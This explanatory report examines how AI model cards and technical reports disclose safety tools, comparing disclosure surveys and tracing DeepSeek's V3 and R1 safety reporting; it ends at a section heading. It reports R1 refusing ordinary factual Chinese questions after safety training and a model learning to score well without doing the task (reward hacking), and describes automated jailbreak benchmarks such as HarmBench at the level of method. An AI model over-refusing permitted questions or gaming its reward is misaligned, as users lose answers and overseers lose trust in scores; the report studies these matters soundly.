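# Thin safety sections in AI model cards and the tracing of safety-tool adoption in China and the United States

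## What would a model card have to say to show that a safety tool was used?

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe what the model is, how well it performs and what its limits are. For the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, the card is often the first place where outsiders can look to learn how the developer made the model safe, and sometimes the only one. Developers can do this safety work with tools that researchers and companies offer as free downloads, such as classifiers that flag dangerous requests, lists of harmful questions, and software that attacks a model to find its weak points. Outsiders can see little evidence of a download, so anyone who wants to know whether a Chinese developer relies on an American safety tool, or the reverse, often has to rely on a few sentences in the documents released with the model.

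### Model cards, system cards and technical reports

The model card began as a proposal from a group mostly at Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) suggested that every released model come with a record of one or two pages under nine headings, including intended use, evaluation data, training data and ethical considerations. The paper included two samples, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. The researchers mainly worried that a model could work well on average but badly for some groups of people, so they wanted developers to report test results for each group.

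Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to name the datasets behind their test results and explain why they chose them, but conceded that details of training data "may not be possible to provide in practice". None of the prompts in their original model card form concerns the filters or attack software a developer might have used, so a developer can complete the form honestly without naming a safety tool.

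Most people now see model cards on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for anyone to download. The card there is the README file on the model's page. It has a metadata header, which is a block of labelled fields that software can read (language, licence, base model, datasets), and free text below it. According to Hugging Face's guide *Model Cards*, whatever a developer lists in the datasets field appears on the page under "Datasets used to train". The guide has no field for a classifier that filters conversations, or for attack software. Developers have to describe those in the free text, where Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* provides an optional section on risks such as violence and child safety. The card itself is also optional, according to Hugging Face's online course.

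A system card is longer than a model card and covers the whole product people use. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare the model to an engine that cannot go anywhere without the rest of the car. They credit Meta with formalising system cards, on the argument that risk arises where data, model and product meet. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their leading models, including results from pre-release safety tests and, in OpenAI's case, from outside evaluators. Meta's 22 cards mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. Microsoft publishes much the same information as "Transparency Notes", and Google prefers the term model card, so a document's title does not reliably show what it contains.

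The technical report is the developer's own paper on how it built and tested the model. It is written for other researchers and usually appears without peer review. A model's release documents are its model card, system card and technical report, and the developer may mention a safety tool in any of them. Someone who reads only the repository page can easily miss a tool described in an appendix to the report.

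### The tools

A guard model is a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The best-known example is Meta's Llama Guard, a fine-tuned version of a small Llama 2 model (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). It reads a user's message or a chatbot's reply and outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories the text violates. The six original categories range from violence and hate to suicide and self-harm. Meta made the weights public, and developers can change the categories by rewriting the instructions.

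*Do-Not-Answer* is a test set of 939 questions that a responsible model should decline or rebut, sorted into twelve types of harm. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built it at LibrAI, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and the University of Melbourne, so it is neither American nor Chinese. A person or another model, called the judge, still has to decide whether each answer is harmful. Wang and colleagues tried both OpenAI's GPT-4 and their own small classifiers as judges, with comparable overall results. A developer who names only the test set therefore hasn't identified the judge.

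HarmBench goes further by packaging the attacks and the judging together. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists 510 harmful behaviours, such as helping with a cyberattack. An attack method turns each behaviour into test prompts, the target model answers, and a classifier marks each answer as a success or failure for the attacker. The share of successes is the attack success rate. The team ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. It also found that the answer length allowed in earlier evaluations could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The project also released its own language-model judge, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek later used HarmBench in its safety testing.

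Red-teaming means probing a model for harmful behaviour as an attacker would, and a red-teaming tool can be a collection of prompts or a piece of software. Promptfoo is a program that developers use to scan a model or application for weaknesses. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying the company behind Promptfoo and would keep building the open-source version. Promptfoo advertises that evaluations run entirely on the user's own machine, which is good for privacy but also means that a developer could run it every day without anyone outside knowing.

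The last kind is the safety dataset for training. To train Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues started with harmlessness data that Anthropic had released. They kept only the first human message of each conversation, generated new replies with one of Meta's internal models, and had their own red team label the results. They used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 labelled prompts and responses for training and the rest for testing.

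### Why it matters who uses whose tools

The United States and China are rivals in AI, and both governments have reason to wonder whether safety practices spread between the two countries. Free tools are one way this could happen without a treaty. Mazeika and colleagues used a summary of the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI to guide their choice of behaviours for HarmBench, so a Chinese developer that runs HarmBench is checking its model against a list shaped by four American companies' rules. If developers in both countries ran the same tests, regulators could also compare the results. Researchers have a further reason to trace these tools, because whatever a tool misses can spread along with its standards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hidden heritage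 problem", in which people who build on an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) often cannot tell whether its refusals and norms came from an earlier system. Developers who use the same tool may still apply different standards, since they can replace Llama Guard's categories with their own. An official who wants to fund open tools because they spread good practice abroad needs evidence that foreign developers use them, and of what they use them for.

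### Five roles, and the sentence that would establish each

Adoption means using a tool in training, testing or deployment. A tool can appear in release documents in five roles, two of which do not count as adoption.

A developer may cite a safety tool without using it. Wang and colleagues mention a collection of 38,961 red-team attacks by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, fault it for lacking labelled responses, and build their own set. Inan and colleagues credit the same collection as the source of their training prompts. A count of citations would treat the two papers alike. A sentence such as "Related test sets include HarmBench" would suit a mere citation, but it leaves open whether the developer also ran HarmBench. To rule that out, the developer would have to add "which we did not run".

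The developer may instead quote a result from someone else's run. An example in Hugging Face's guide lists a score of 64.59 on a reasoning benchmark for Yi-34B, a model by the Chinese company 01.AI, and credits it to the Open LLM Leaderboard. The benchmark doesn't measure safety, but a card could credit a safety score in the same way. Hugging Face's newer format, documented in *Evaluation Results*, requires only a dataset, a task and a value for each score. The source is optional, and any member of the public can propose a score for any model, which the model's page displays with a "community" badge. Someone other than the developer may therefore have produced and posted a safety score on a model's page.

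A paper about a safety tool can also be mistaken for evidence that a developer used it. Wang and colleagues tested six models on their Do-Not-Answer questions, and the Chinese model ChatGLM2 came last. The result shows how ChatGLM2 behaved, not whether its developers ever used Do-Not-Answer.

The first role that counts as adoption is running the tool as a test. "We ran HarmBench on the released weights" establishes this, but "Evaluated on HarmBench: 14%" does not, because it leaves out who ran the evaluation. A useful sentence would also name the judge, which can itself be a foreign tool. For example, a Chinese developer that runs a Chinese test set but has GPT-4 mark the answers is relying on an American model.

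To show that a dataset was used for training, the developer has to state that it trained on the data, as Inan and colleagues did, and preferably say which part. Listing the dataset in Hugging Face's datasets field makes the same claim. The type of tool does not by itself show how it was used. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, built automated attacks into a training method to make models refuse more reliably. A guard model such as Llama Guard can clean training data, judge test answers or filter live conversations, so "We use Llama Guard" does not show which of these the developer did.

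A safety tool used as a filter is part of a service. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish defences that change the model itself from those that sit around it. Filters belong to the second group, so people who download an open-weight model don't get the filter on the developer's website unless the developer releases it too. A model card would show this kind of use if it included a statement such as "Our chat service checks every prompt and answer with Llama Guard and blocks what it flags". A card for an open-weight model may instead advise users to put a guard model in front of it, but that advice isn't evidence of what the developer does on its own servers.

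### A card entry that would settle the matter

Here is an invented entry for an invented open-weight model, with one tool in each role.

> **Outside safety tools, Larch-32B (updated June 2026).** We fine-tuned Larch on 20,000 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, with answers that our own staff wrote. In February we tested the final weights on all 939 Do-Not-Answer questions. GPT-4 judged the answers and marked 19 as harmful. The HarmBench attack success rate of 14% on this page comes from a university group, whose paper we link. We did not run HarmBench. Our hosted chat service runs the first version of Llama Guard, with Meta's original categories, on every prompt and answer and withholds whatever it marks unsafe. The downloadable weights come without a filter. Our technical report mentions Promptfoo, but we have not used it. We used no other outside safety tool or judge in training,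 testing or deployment.

The entry is shorter than many licence notices. Its closing line lets a reader distinguish tools the developer didn't use from tools it didn't mention. The entry would still be the developer's own account, though an outsider with the weights could put the 939 questions to Larch again and see whether 19 is a believable count. Hugging Face also gives a "verified" badge to some evaluations run on its own service. Outsiders could not check the claim about the filter in the same way.

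Real cards seldom come close to this. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often stop at general warnings, and they have drafted a much longer template that would cover several of the same points. Developers would state whether an outside model shaped the training or served for "evaluation or judging only", and they would name the judge and the set of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) they used for testing. For filtering, though, the template has a yes-or-no box and a column for notes, so a developer could tick "yes" without naming the filter.

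## How much do model cards say about safety?

Most developers write something about safety in their model cards, but few report a safety test in enough detail for anyone to repeat it. Four teams of researchers measured safety disclosure in 2025 and early 2026, using different samples and counting different things. None of them counted how often developers name a guard model, a safety dataset or a red-teaming tool, so their results don't show which safety tools developers use.

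### How many cards mention safety

Chae and colleagues took the 500 models with the most downloads on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and checked each for words related to safety, a licence and an acceptable use policy (the developer's rules on what people may do with the model). Of the 500 models, 498 (99.6%) had a card. The team found what it calls "safety-specific fields" for 376 models (75.2%), a licence for 425 (85.0%) and an acceptable use policy for only 106 (21.2%).

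Chae and colleagues counted a usage policy only if a model's card or licence referred to it. They therefore left out the policy that Alibaba, a Chinese company, has published for its Qwen models. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, and including them would have raised the share of models with a policy to about 40%. The lower figure is correct for the cards, but it understates how many of the models have rules on misuse.

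The amount of safety vocabulary in a card depended mainly on its developer. Cards from Meta and Google tended to have many of the words on the team's list, while most Qwen cards had few. Keyword counts were almost unrelated to downloads. The team fitted several kinds of curve to the two, and none explained even 1% of the variation (R² below 0.01). In a software comparison of the cards' full text, those from the same developer clustered together, which suggests that companies reuse a house style.

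All 500 models are popular, so the survey can't show whether obscure models come with thinner cards. The 96 Qwen cards probably share much of their wording, so the 500 cards reflect fewer than 500 separate decisions about what to disclose.

Researchers noticed the gap before most of these models existed. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards, and Chae and colleagues cite their study as evidence of "notable deficiencies" in how developers describe limitations and evaluations. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards for models of different types and sizes, recording whether each card detailed, merely mentioned or omitted each of 11 subjects. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, performance metrics and computing requirements. About 65% addressed safety evaluation and about 60% addressed bias and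 fairness, though often superficially.

Mamirov and colleagues also showed that inconsistent section names make model cards hard to search. They found 947 different names, including 97 for usage information, 52 for evaluation and 38 for training. A researcher who looks only under "Safety" will therefore miss tests reported under other headings.

### What the keywords catch

The 75.2% figure probably overstates how many developers discuss safety. It is most likely the share of models whose cards contain at least one word from a list of keywords, because Chae and colleagues don't define "safety-specific fields" and the keywords are the only safety content they describe searching for. The list groups the keywords under twelve risks of generative AI identified by NIST, the American standards agency. Many of the keywords are common in any description of a model. Any word beginning with "capabilit"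 counts toward chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "capabilities" also counts toward information security. A card that mentions "strong reasoning capabilities" would therefore count in both categories.

Those two categories were the largest, with 288 models for information security and 256 for weapons. A card that mentions synthetic training data would also count toward obscene and abusive content, because "synthetic" is one of that category's keywords. Harmful bias came third, with 183 models, and its keywords are less likely to match unrelated text.

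The list also omits much of the vocabulary of safety testing, including "red team", "jailbreak", "refusal" and all tool names. For example, a developer could write, "HarmBench attacks succeeded 14% of the time before release, and Llama Guard filters our chat service." That sentence would be more informative about safety than most cards, but a search for the keywords as whole words would miss it. A search that also matched parts of words would count the "harm" in HarmBench.

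Adding "red team" to the list wouldn't solve the problem, because a developer can red-team a model with its own staff and prompts. The phrase would show only that the developer claims to have done some kind of testing.

### How much detail developers give

Two other teams graded what developers disclosed, which gives a better picture than counting words. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) read 186 reports that developers had released with their models and scored each on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content (such as hate speech), unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of data workers and content moderators. A report got 0 for leaving the subject out, 1 for a vague mention such as "Our model can exhibit X", 2 for a concrete result such as a benchmark score, and 3 for explaining the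 test well enough for readers to make sense of the result.

The average score was 0.72. Developers covered sensitive content, the subject closest to what Llama Guard and HarmBench deal with, more consistently than the other subjects. Even so, American reports averaged only 1.15 on it and Chinese reports 0.65. A typical American developer did little more than mention the problem, and several Chinese developers didn't mention it at all.

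Across all seven subjects, the United States averaged 0.70 and China 0.31, but the gaps between companies within each country are wider than the gap between the two countries. Google averaged 1.17, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 0 on all seven. In China, DeepSeek averaged 0.77 and Tencent 0.

Reuel and colleagues contrast these scores with an average of 2.62 for evaluations by outsiders, such as academics and non-profit groups. Part of the difference is because the team searched for outside evaluations of each subject, so nearly every study had something to report on it, while a developer's report got a zero for each subject it skipped. The team checked only whether developers had reported something, not whether their tests were sound.

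Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, asked a wider set of questions about fewer developers. Their index, now in its third edition, has 100 yes-or-no indicators, ranging from the sources of a company's training data to the number of people who use its products. The 2025 edition covered 13 companies and included Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, for the first time. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the team wrote reports on the other six, including both Chinese companies, from public material. Two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each.

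The risk indicators are the most useful for anyone interested in safety tools, because they cover whether a developer ran a test and published the result. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Nine listed the risks they had considered, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat the risk tests.

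Eight companies described the safeguards they had added after the main training run, and three reported how well those safeguards worked, but none published enough for an outsider to check.

### Are developers disclosing less than before?

The average score in the Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures come from different tests. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, changed another 36 and kept nine. They also made several indicators harder. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even in terms as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. The companies changed too, and the newcomer xAI pulled the average down. Seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 in 2024.

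Some of the decline is real. Among companies that returned from 2024, Meta lost 29 points and the French company Mistral lost 37, compared with 2 for Amazon, 5 for Anthropic and 6 for Google. A harder test may explain the small drops, but it is unlikely to be the only reason Meta lost half its score. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information. For example, the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it had used for training but stopped doing so in 2025, although it remained one of the highest scorers.

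Reuel and colleagues applied one scale to models of different ages, so their scores are easier to compare over time. Meta's OPT model in 2022 and its first two Llama models in 2023 got the top score for both bias and sensitive content. None of Meta's releases from Llama 3 onwards scored above 1 on either.

The evidence for a decline is stronger for particular companies, such as Meta, than for the industry as a whole. The average across all seven subjects fell to 0.28 for models released in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 0.66 in the third, close to its level in early 2024. Each quarter in this period covers only 11 to 22 models, so one company's releases can shift the average considerably.

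### Why the surveys disagree about who is open

Assessments differ most on xAI. Mamirov and colleagues put it among the best developers, at about 80%, but it tied for last in the Transparency Index and scored zero throughout the study of social impacts.

The 80% comes from an automated system that Mamirov and colleagues ran on 50 models for less than $3 in total. For each item on a checklist, the system searches the web for relevant documents and passes them to three language models. Each model labels the disclosure as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. Safety evaluation is worth 25% of the total score, and critical risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, another 20%.

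This weighting favours xAI. According to Mamirov and colleagues, its Grok 4.1 model card concentrates on dangerous uses, refusals and resistance to attacks. Wan and colleagues devote 34 of their 100 indicators to the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and energy, and xAI scored at most three points on them.

Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, xAI's flagship in May 2025. The Grok 4.1 card came out that November, and xAI may simply have published more in between.

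The automated scores also deserve less trust. Mamirov and colleagues don't report checking them against human readers. Their text describes a checklist of 23 items, but their table has 36, so it isn't clear which version produced the scores. Wan and colleagues tried a similar automated search on the six companies that hadn't submitted reports and compared it with their own reading. On average, the search missed information that the humans had found for eight indicators per company. It also returned material that only looked relevant, which experts had to remove, so a system without such experts may give credit too easily.

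The same experiment showed that human readers also miss things. For the average company, the automated search found useful information that the human team had overlooked on 13 of the 100 indicators, even though the researchers had spent weeks on the task. When a survey records that a company disclosed nothing, the researchers may not have found the right page.

The rankings of DeepSeek and Anthropic also differ because the two studies scored different subjects. Reuel and colleagues gave DeepSeek a higher average than Anthropic (0.77 against 0.51), while in the Transparency Index Anthropic met 60% of the risk indicators and DeepSeek 20%. DeepSeek gained much of its lead in the first study by reporting its costs. That study excluded subjects such as biosecurity, and Anthropic's long reports on cyber risk and on how its models behave as agents would have added little to its score.

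A company can answer questions about its model freely and still publish a thin report with it, as AI21 Labs did. It scored 66 in the Transparency Index, having gained 19 points after companies saw their draft scores and could add information. This was the largest gain of any company (the average was about 10). Reuel and colleagues gave it 0.29 out of 3 for what it had published with its models. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't submit their own reports, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that did scored considerably higher. Some of the gap between Chinese companies and the leaders may therefore reflect how willing each company was to work with an American research team.

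### Hidden heritage

A developer could list every tool it had used and still leave out one that shaped its model. Chae and colleagues trace the "hidden heritage" of refusals and norms to the ways one model can influence another even when its weights aren't copied. A developer can use another company's model to generate training examples or grade answers during training, imitate that model's preferences, or train a small model to reproduce a larger one's answers (known as distillation).

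Suppose an American company filters its model's training data with Llama Guard, and a Chinese company then trains its own model on the American model's answers. The Chinese company could truthfully report using no outside safety tool, although Llama Guard's filtering would probably have influenced its model. An outsider could also make the opposite mistake, concluding from similar refusals that a Chinese developer had used American safety data when it had only trained on an American model's ordinary answers.

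Chae and colleagues write that developers rarely disclose these influences in a standard form, but they give no count, and their keywords weren't designed to detect them. The nearest figure is from Wan and colleagues, who found that seven of 13 companies disclosed which models their flagship derived from, including any teacher model used for distillation. Outsiders can't rule out an inherited influence for the other six.

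Licences sometimes show part of a model's origins. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, come with both DeepSeek's own MIT licence and the licence terms of the models it started from, so a user can at least identify those models.

### What a named tool would earn

The surveys contain little information about tools. To illustrate this, the table shows how much credit each team would probably give the developer for the invented sentence about HarmBench and Llama Guard.

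| Survey | What the team recorded | Likely credit for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Keywords, use policies and licences | None |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Detailed, mentioned or absent, for each weighted item | Some of the 4 points for jailbreaks and the 4 for risk mitigation, out of 100 |
| Reuel and colleagues | A score from 0 to 3 on seven subjects | A 2 for sensitive content |
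| Wan and colleagues | Yes or no on 100 indicators | A point for testing risks before release and one for protecting its own products |

A developer that named its safety tools would score somewhat higher than one that said nothing, except in the keyword count. But a developer that wrote "our in-house attacks succeeded 14% of the time, and a filter protects our chat service" would get about the same credit, and none of the published totals would distinguish it from the developer that named its tools.

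The dataset that Reuel and colleagues released records the model's name, size, version and provider, the source of each report and the subject, but has no field for the name of the test. The team must have come across many benchmark names while scoring, since it gives a result on a named benchmark as an example of what earns a score of 2. Mamirov and colleagues recommend that developers give "exact benchmark names". Their checklist mentions one test, a set of questions about social bias called BBQ, but they don't report how many developers used it.

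Safety datasets are even harder to find in these surveys. Wan and colleagues ask each company for its five largest sources of public data. For a model trained on much of the public web, a dataset as small as the one used to train Llama Guard would never be among them. A company could therefore get full marks on that indicator without naming any safety datasets.

The checklist weights also make missing red-teaming results less visible. Mamirov and colleagues ranked subjects by the points that developers lost across all 50 models, and the top three were deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). These subjects are worth four points per model, so the maximum loss on each was 200. Red-teaming results are worth one point, so even if every developer had left them out, the loss would have been 50 points, far below the top three.

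The surveys can still help researchers trace tools. Reuel and colleagues' dataset gives the source for each score, and Wan and colleagues published the full report on each company, including the disclosures behind its points. A researcher could list every tool named in those documents. The list would already be out of date, because all four teams collected their material before February 2026 and developers in both countries have released major models since.

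## What did DeepSeek disclose about safety before peer review?

DeepSeek releases its models' weights and explains in long papers how it trained them. Before *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in 2025, the company had released four papers on its main chat models: DeepSeek LLM in January 2024, V2 in May, V3 in December and R1 in January 2025. The last two show that DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid harmful answers. DeepSeek does not report in either paper how the finished model responds to harmful requests, or name a safety dataset, guard model or red-teaming tool that it used in training.

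The *Nature* version was not DeepSeek's first disclosure about safety training, because DeepSeek had described harmlessness training in January 2025. Whether it was the first to disclose safety test results depends on the 2024 DeepSeek LLM paper. Do-Not-Answer came out in 2023, so DeepSeek could have run it by then. If the paper contains a Do-Not-Answer score, DeepSeek published a safety test result more than a year before the *Nature* version appeared.

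### V3 and the grader's safety score

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is more than 50 pages long, and many of those pages cover hardware and cost. Its section on post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, uses the word "safety" once, as a column heading in a table.

The table has scores from RewardBench, an American benchmark that tests how well a model picks the better of two answers. V3 scored 87.0 in the safety category, and 89.5 when DeepSeek took the majority of six votes from it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest safety score in the table, 91.1. These scores measure how well V3 grades answers, and a model that can recognise a dangerous answer can still give one when a user asks.

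DeepSeek wanted V3 to be a good grader because it was using V3 to train itself. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and training pushes the model towards answers like those that scored well. A program can score a maths answer, but open-ended answers need a judge, so DeepSeek used V3's own votes. It credited this method to "constitutional AI", which Anthropic introduced in 2022 to make models less harmful. In that method, a model grades answers against a written list of principles, so that people don't have to label each one.

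DeepSeek writes that adding "constitutional inputs" can steer V3, but it publishes none of them, so readers cannot tell whether its principles covered weapons, hate speech, politics or good manners. The method was designed to make models harmless, but the only improvement DeepSeek reports is in "subjective evaluations", which measure how much judges like the answers.

RewardBench and Constitutional AI are both American, but they show different things about adoption. DeepSeek ran RewardBench, which counts as adoption, although it was testing a grader and safety was only one of four categories. Constitutional AI is a technique described in a paper, so DeepSeek could apply it without downloading anything from Anthropic. The credit therefore shows that an American idea reached China, but not whether any safety data or software did.

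The rest of the report has little that would help trace safety tools. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples. For the non-reasoning examples, an earlier model, V2.5, wrote the responses and human annotators checked that they were correct. DeepSeek also trained a separate reward model (a model that scores answers) on "preference data", but doesn't give the data's size, source or subject matter. It lists coding, maths, writing, role-playing and question answering as examples of the prompts it used in reinforcement learning.

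DeepSeek also doesn't discuss safety in its description of the live service. It explains that the smallest unit for generating text uses 320 GPUs and that it adjusts the load between parts of the model about every ten minutes, but it doesn't mention a filter on prompts or answers. DeepSeek may have had one, and may also have used a guard model to clean its training data. The report doesn't rule out either.

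### What DeepSeek names when the subject is capability

DeepSeek was more specific about its other evaluation tools. Its main table for the V3 chat model has 22 rows of scores, and the report identifies the collection of prompts used for several of the tests, the software behind the coding results and the exact version of GPT-4 that judged the open-ended answers. The R1 paper also explains that DeepSeek copied some of OpenAI's published scores for the o1 model instead of running the tests itself because the o1 service was hard to reach from mainland China.

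A safety section needs almost exactly that kind of sentence. DeepSeek also did not seem reluctant to say that it relied on an American judge, so a habit of skipping details does not easily explain the missing safety tools. Either DeepSeek used few outside safety tools, or it considered them less worth reporting than a maths benchmark.

### Harmlessness training in the first R1 paper

The 22 January version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains more about safety. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages, starting from the V3 base model, which had no post-training. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand worked examples, then ran reinforcement learning on maths, code, science and logic. Next it went back to the base model and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by the second-stage model. Finally, it used more reinforcement learning to make R1 more helpful, less harmful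 and better at reasoning.

In that last stage, DeepSeek reports, it scored helpfulness only on the final summary but harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning R1 writes out before it answers. This makes sense for an open-weight model, because anyone running R1 can read the reasoning, and a refusal at the end is little use if the reasoning already contains the harmful instructions.

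The paper doesn't identify what did the scoring. DeepSeek refers to "reward models" and says it built on the V3 pipeline, with a similar mix of preference pairs and training prompts. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one, and the pairs about harm would be the safety dataset. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* doesn't describe the pairs about harm either. They could have come from DeepSeek's own annotators, V3's votes, Anthropic's public harmlessness data or a mixture.

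DeepSeek avoided reward models when training R1-Zero, a sister model trained only with reinforcement learning, partly because a model can learn to score well without doing the task properly (reward hacking). But it did use reward models to train R1 for harmlessness. An independent test such as HarmBench would have helped to show whether R1 had become safer or had only learned to score well with its reward model. The paper has no such test. None of the 21 rows in its main results table is about harm, and its list of R1's shortcomings covers weaker role-playing, mixed languages, sensitivity to prompts and software engineering.

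### Two sentences about refusals

The first R1 paper uses the word "safety" only in two neighbouring sentences, which explain why R1 scored lower than the older V3 on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese. R1 answered 63.7% correctly and V3 68.0%. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to R1's "tendency to refuse answering certain queries after safety RL" (reinforcement learning) and says R1 could have scored over 70% without it.

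The remark is good evidence that safety training took place, because DeepSeek had nothing to gain by inventing an excuse that made its model look over-cautious. It also shows that the training changed R1's behaviour on prompts outside the training set. On DeepSeek's figures, R1 lost at least six correct answers in every hundred as a result.

That estimate is uncertain because DeepSeek doesn't explain whether it measured the 70% on a version of R1 without safety training or calculated it by excluding refusals. The comparison with V3 is also uncertain, since the V3 report gives V3 a score of 64.8 on the same benchmark, only about one point above R1. Claude's score differs by about four points between the two papers, so the test conditions probably changed.

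More important for tracing tools, DeepSeek doesn't identify the questions R1 refused. These were factual questions rather than requests for dangerous instructions, and R1 did better than V3 on the English SimpleQA (30.1% against 24.9%). One plausible explanation is that "safety" here included Chinese rules on political content, which would affect a Chinese question set more than an English one. If so, American safety datasets would have been little help for part of the training, and DeepSeek would have needed its own data or a Chinese source. That is an inference from two scores, and a list of the refused questions would confirm or refute it.

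The phrase "safety RL" doesn't appear in the description of the four stages. It most likely refers to the harmlessness part of the last stage, but it could also refer to a separate round of training that DeepSeek never described.

### Seven models without the harmlessness stage

DeepSeek released eight models with the paper, and by its own account only R1 went through the harmlessness stage. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format. The other six are smaller models, built by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1-style examples, and DeepSeek states that it did no reinforcement learning on them.

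The examples don't fill the gap because they are the 800,000 from the third stage, which DeepSeek collected before harmlessness training began. About 200,000 of them didn't involve reasoning. DeepSeek says these cover writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. Some came from V3's fine-tuning data, so they may include a few refusals.

Any safety behavior in the six models probably comes largely from the companies that made the originals. The largest of the six was built from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned as an assistant. If the DeepSeek version refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may be left over from Meta's safety work. This is another case of hidden heritage, although here the original model is known.

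Influence could also run from R1 to American models. In its release note for R1, DeepSeek told users they could train their own models on the outputs of its paid service.

### The model card

Few people who download R1 will read the paper, and the model card gives them mainly practical help. It links to DeepSeek's chat website and to the V3 repository for instructions on running the full model, and it gives commands for starting the smaller ones. Its usage recommendations cover settings for running and benchmarking the models. They would have been a natural place to warn that the smaller models had not gone through the harmlessness stage, or to suggest a guard model.

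Companies that host R1, such as FriendliAI, repeat the model card on their own sites. If DeepSeek leaves a tool out of the card, it is also missing from the copies, and a researcher who searches several hosting sites is reading the same document several times.

### Did disclosure grow?

DeepSeek wrote more about safety in the first R1 paper than in the V3 report, but named fewer tools. The V3 report names a benchmark and a borrowed method but doesn't describe harmlessness training. The R1 paper describes that training without naming anything used in it. The papers appeared about a month apart and share much of their training pipeline, so the difference is too small to count as a trend. If the January 2024 paper reports a Do-Not-Answer score, disclosure was uneven over the whole period, with a published safety score at the start and none for V3 or R1, the two models that made DeepSeek famous.

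| Release | Safety content | Tools named | Roles left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM (January 2024) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | A score for V3 as a grader of safety answers | RewardBench; constitutional AI (a method) | Safety training data, tests of V3's own answers, filter on the service |
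| DeepSeek-R1, first paper (January 2025) | A paragraph on harmlessness training; two sentences on refusals | None | Safety training data, reward model, safety tests and their judge, filter on the service |

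## What did DeepSeek's peer-reviewed safety report reveal about its tools?

On 17 September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). About eleven of the 82 pages in its supplement are a safety report. In it DeepSeek names six public safety benchmarks, a leaderboard and the model that judged the answers, far more than it had named in the V3 report and the first R1 paper. But DeepSeek ran only two of the six benchmarks itself, and it built the filter for its hosted service from its own model. Among outside tools, it relied most on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

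### How the safety report came about

Peer review appears to have prompted DeepSeek's safety disclosures. The team added details about R1's safety and the kinds of data it had learned from in response to referees' comments, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a *Nature* news story reprinted in *Scientific American*. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, called this "a very welcome precedent", because outsiders find it hard to judge a model's risks when its developer shares little about how it was made. *Nature* published an editorial on the subject, *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), a day after it published the paper.

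A date in the safety report fits this account. DeepSeek copied some of the report's scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025, three months after it released R1, so it compiled at least part of the comparison with other companies' models after the release. It may have run its own tests earlier.

Nature (2025) publishes referees' reports and authors' replies with every paper submitted since 16 June 2025. For papers submitted earlier, releasing them was the authors' choice. Scientific American describes DeepSeek's replies, so reporters evidently had access to them. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the base model had learned from the web, including any AI-generated text there.

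DeepSeek gives more detail in the supplement, reporting that some web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models. It concedes that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. The model could have learned refusals the same way, which would be another case of hidden heritage.

### A filter built from V3

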